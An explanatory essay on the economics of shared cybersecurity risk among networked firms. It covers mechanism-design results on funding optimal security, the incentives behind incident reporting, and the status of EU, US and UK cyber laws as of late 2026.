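Under a 2013 scheme, every firm proposes how much each firm should spend on security and what price to attach to that spending. The scheme adopts the average of the spending proposals. It fines a firm whose proposal differs from the next firm's, and it sets each firm's price from two other firms' proposals, so a firm can't reduce its bill by naming a low price. At equilibrium, each firm pays for other firms' security in proportion to what it gains from it, firms spend the socially optimal amount, and the payments sum to zero. How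 firms would reach this equilibrium in practice is still an open problem.

A firm may nonetheless prefer to stay out of the scheme. Suppose ten firms share a network. Each has an expected loss of $200 if nobody spends anything on security, and every $14 that any firm spends halves the loss for all ten. Without a scheme, one firm spends $46 and the rest free-ride, leaving each firm with an expected loss of $20. Under the scheme, they spend $92 together, or about $9 each, which reduces each firm's expected loss to $2 and its total cost to about $11.

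But if one firm refuses to join, the other nine will still spend 90 between them. The outsider pays nothing and has an expected loss of about 2.2, so refusing is five times cheaper than joining. Each firm prefers the scheme to no scheme, and prefers most of all that the others run it without the firm itself. (Naghizadeh and Liu's own counterexample needs protection to be so expensive that the outsider would choose to spend a negative amount. The ten-firm case supports the same conclusion without that flaw.)

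Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) proved in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* that no system of taxes and rewards can guarantee socially optimal protection in every network while also keeping participation voluntary and avoiding a budget deficit. One of their proofs uses a star-shaped network, with a hub that affects everyone else.

A simplified version, in which only the hub's spending matters, shows why. Every firm, including the hub, has an expected loss of $200 if the hub spends nothing, and, as before, every $14 the hub spends halves that loss. On its own, the hub would spend $46. The table shows the smallest payment the hub would accept to spend what a planner would choose, and the most the other firms would pay rather than stay out of the deal.

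| Firms that depend on the hub | Total gain from the planner's level | Hub must receive at least | Others would pay at most, together | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 48 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 40 | 726 | 55 | 0.5 | 54 |

With four dependent firms, each gains 16 if the hub spends what a planner would choose. But if one firm stays out, the hub and the other three will still agree on nearly the same spending, and the outsider gets 15 of that 16 without paying. Each firm will therefore pay at most 1 to take part. Each will contribute less as the number of firms that benefit grows, so the scheme fails most badly when the potential benefit is largest.

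Naghizadeh and Liu compared two well-known designs. The 2013 Externality mechanism balances its budget but can't guarantee that firms join. The Pivotal mechanism charges or pays each firm according to how its participation changes the other firms' costs. Every firm joins, but the mechanism can lose money. With four dependent firms, it would pay the hub 64 and collect about 2 from the others.

The result rules out a scheme that works in every network, but some networks are easier. Firms join more readily if they would have to protect themselves after opting out. Naghizadeh and Liu found cases in which both designs satisfied all the conditions, including some where firms that relied heavily on others could pay the firms whose security mattered most. Their second proof, based on the weakest link, is less worrying than it looks. It uses a smoothed formula, and the closer that formula gets to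 a true weakest link, the more firms it takes for the scheme to fail.

The proof also assumes that nobody can exclude a firm from the benefit. This is true of worms, because one firm's patched machines protect strangers. It is less true of the service provider, which can charge more for better security and stop serving customers who won't pay. The main obstacle is that customers can't tell whether the provider has become safer, so a certificate they trusted might help them more than a tax would.

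Where exclusion is impossible, a government can either pay the shortfall or make participation compulsory. With 40 dependent firms, a compulsory charge of about $1.40 each would give the hub the $55 it needs, and all of them would gain. Naghizadeh and Liu mention an intermediate option, making participation a condition of doing business with the government. The US government is about to use its buying power similarly. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, reports that contractors will have to adopt strict security standards and report breaches within 72 hours.

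### What incident reporting can correct

A firm that reports an attack helps others defend themselves but is not paid for doing so. As Chris Butera of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said, "one organization's detection is another's protection" (quoted in Mascellino 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Reports could also give insurers the loss data they lack. But reporting a breach does not make a firm consider its customers' losses when it decides what to spend on security, so reporting cannot replace liability or standards.

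Suppose filing a report costs a firm $20,000 in staff and legal time, and one report in 50 lets the agency warn someone in time to avoid a $2 million loss. The average report is then worth $40,000 to others, so requiring it is worthwhile. If the firm has to send four agencies the same facts on four different forms, the cost rises to $80,000 while the benefit stays at $40,000, so the requirement is no longer worthwhile.

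American utilities risk having to report a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber of a Government Accountability Office panel.

Confidential reporting is easier to enforce than public disclosure. If publicity would cost a firm $1 million and the authorities discover one concealed breach in ten, only a fine above $10 million gives the firm a reason to disclose. If a confidential report costs it $20,000, a fine of just over $200,000 is enough. A firm can also avoid having to report breaches by making little effort to detect them. Any rule that punishes firms for being breached, including liability, gives them a reason to conceal breaches. A government that combines such rules with a duty to report therefore has to protect the information firms report.

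Public disclosure helps investors, who may otherwise not know how exposed a company is. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* mentions a 2006 proposal by Griffith that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require companies to disclose details of the liability insurance they buy for their directors and officers, so that investors could police managers. Disclosing the price of cyber cover could in principle serve the same purpose, but investors would learn little from it at present because premiums respond so weakly to security.

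### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and Britain have mostly chosen standards and reporting. None of the laws below taxes premiums or subsidises protection.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | Security measures; a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 | Adopted in 2022; national laws due by October 2024 |
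| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices | Secure design and updates; a first warning of exploited flaws within 24 hours | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure | Reports of incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | Passed in 2022; final rule still under White House review on 10 November 2026 |
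| SEC disclosure rule (US) | Listed companies | Public disclosure within four business days of judging an incident material | Adopted in July 2023 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Would add data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers to existing rules | Security measures and incident reports | Still a bill in October 2026 |

NIS2 comes closest to addressing the externality. It requires backups, strong login checks where appropriate and attention to suppliers' security, and it explicitly covers managed service providers. For the most important organisations, maximum fines must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Managers must approve the security measures and can be held liable for failures. But the directive generally leaves out small firms, and the number of staff, though easy to check, is a poor guide to how much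 a breach would harm others. For example, a provider with 30 staff may hold the passwords of 40 customers.

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with the common cause, a flaw in a product that many firms use. Makers must design for security and fix flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must also report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. This duty is narrower than Khalid's description, which has makers reporting "significant vulnerabilities" within 24 hours of discovery. A maker that finds a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it doesn't have to report it under this rule. That gives the maker time to prepare a fix but leaves insurers unaware of the shared exposure.

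Neither EU law can make customers install an update. According to Khalid, some managed service providers delayed patching after the 2021 Exchange attack because of compatibility tests and other operational constraints. Better products have fewer flaws, but how long each flaw stays unpatched still depends on firms that bear only part of the losses from delay.

In the United States, CIRCIA is meant to provide the missing information, but its reporting rule hasn't taken effect. Mascellino reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect their reports from disclosure.

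The text of the final DHS rule on cyber incident reporting was not public when the law firm Wiley Rein published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October 2026. Companies had objected to the number of organisations covered, the deadlines and the overlap with other reporting duties. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements.

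The SEC's rule is meant to tell shareholders about losses to their own company, and each company decides whether an incident is material to investors. An attack that costs a provider little but stops work at all its customers may not have to be disclosed. Disclosure can still lead the provider to spend more on security if it makes investors punish poor security, but this increases the provider's own losses without making it take anyone else's into account.

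Britain's existing cyber security regulations date from 2018. They cover essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital service providers, according to a parliamentary debate on the UK cyber bill published by Westminster Brief. The bill would extend them to managed service providers, data centres and critical suppliers, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Models of interdependent security suggest starting with such firms. The Commons sent the bill to the Lords in June. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment of 19 October, meant to help officials learn how security incidents involving AI happen and prevent more of them.

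There is very little evidence yet of what these laws achieve. Two of the five had not taken effect when their status was last reported, and the Cyber Resilience Act's first duties took effect three months ago. The best evidence comes from an older type of law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that US state laws requiring firms to tell people about data breaches had reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 per cent. Part of this modest benefit may come from people protecting themselves after a warning rather than from firms preventing breaches.

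NIS2 may eventually provide a better test, because governments adopted it at different speeds. In May 2025 the European Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 member states for failing to report that they had fully written it into national law. Researchers could compare similar firms in countries that adopted it early and late. The most useful comparison would be between small firms the directive doesn't cover whose suppliers had to improve their security and those whose suppliers didn't. If breaches fell more among the firms whose suppliers had to improve, the law would have reduced harm to others, which a firm's own insurance policy can't do.
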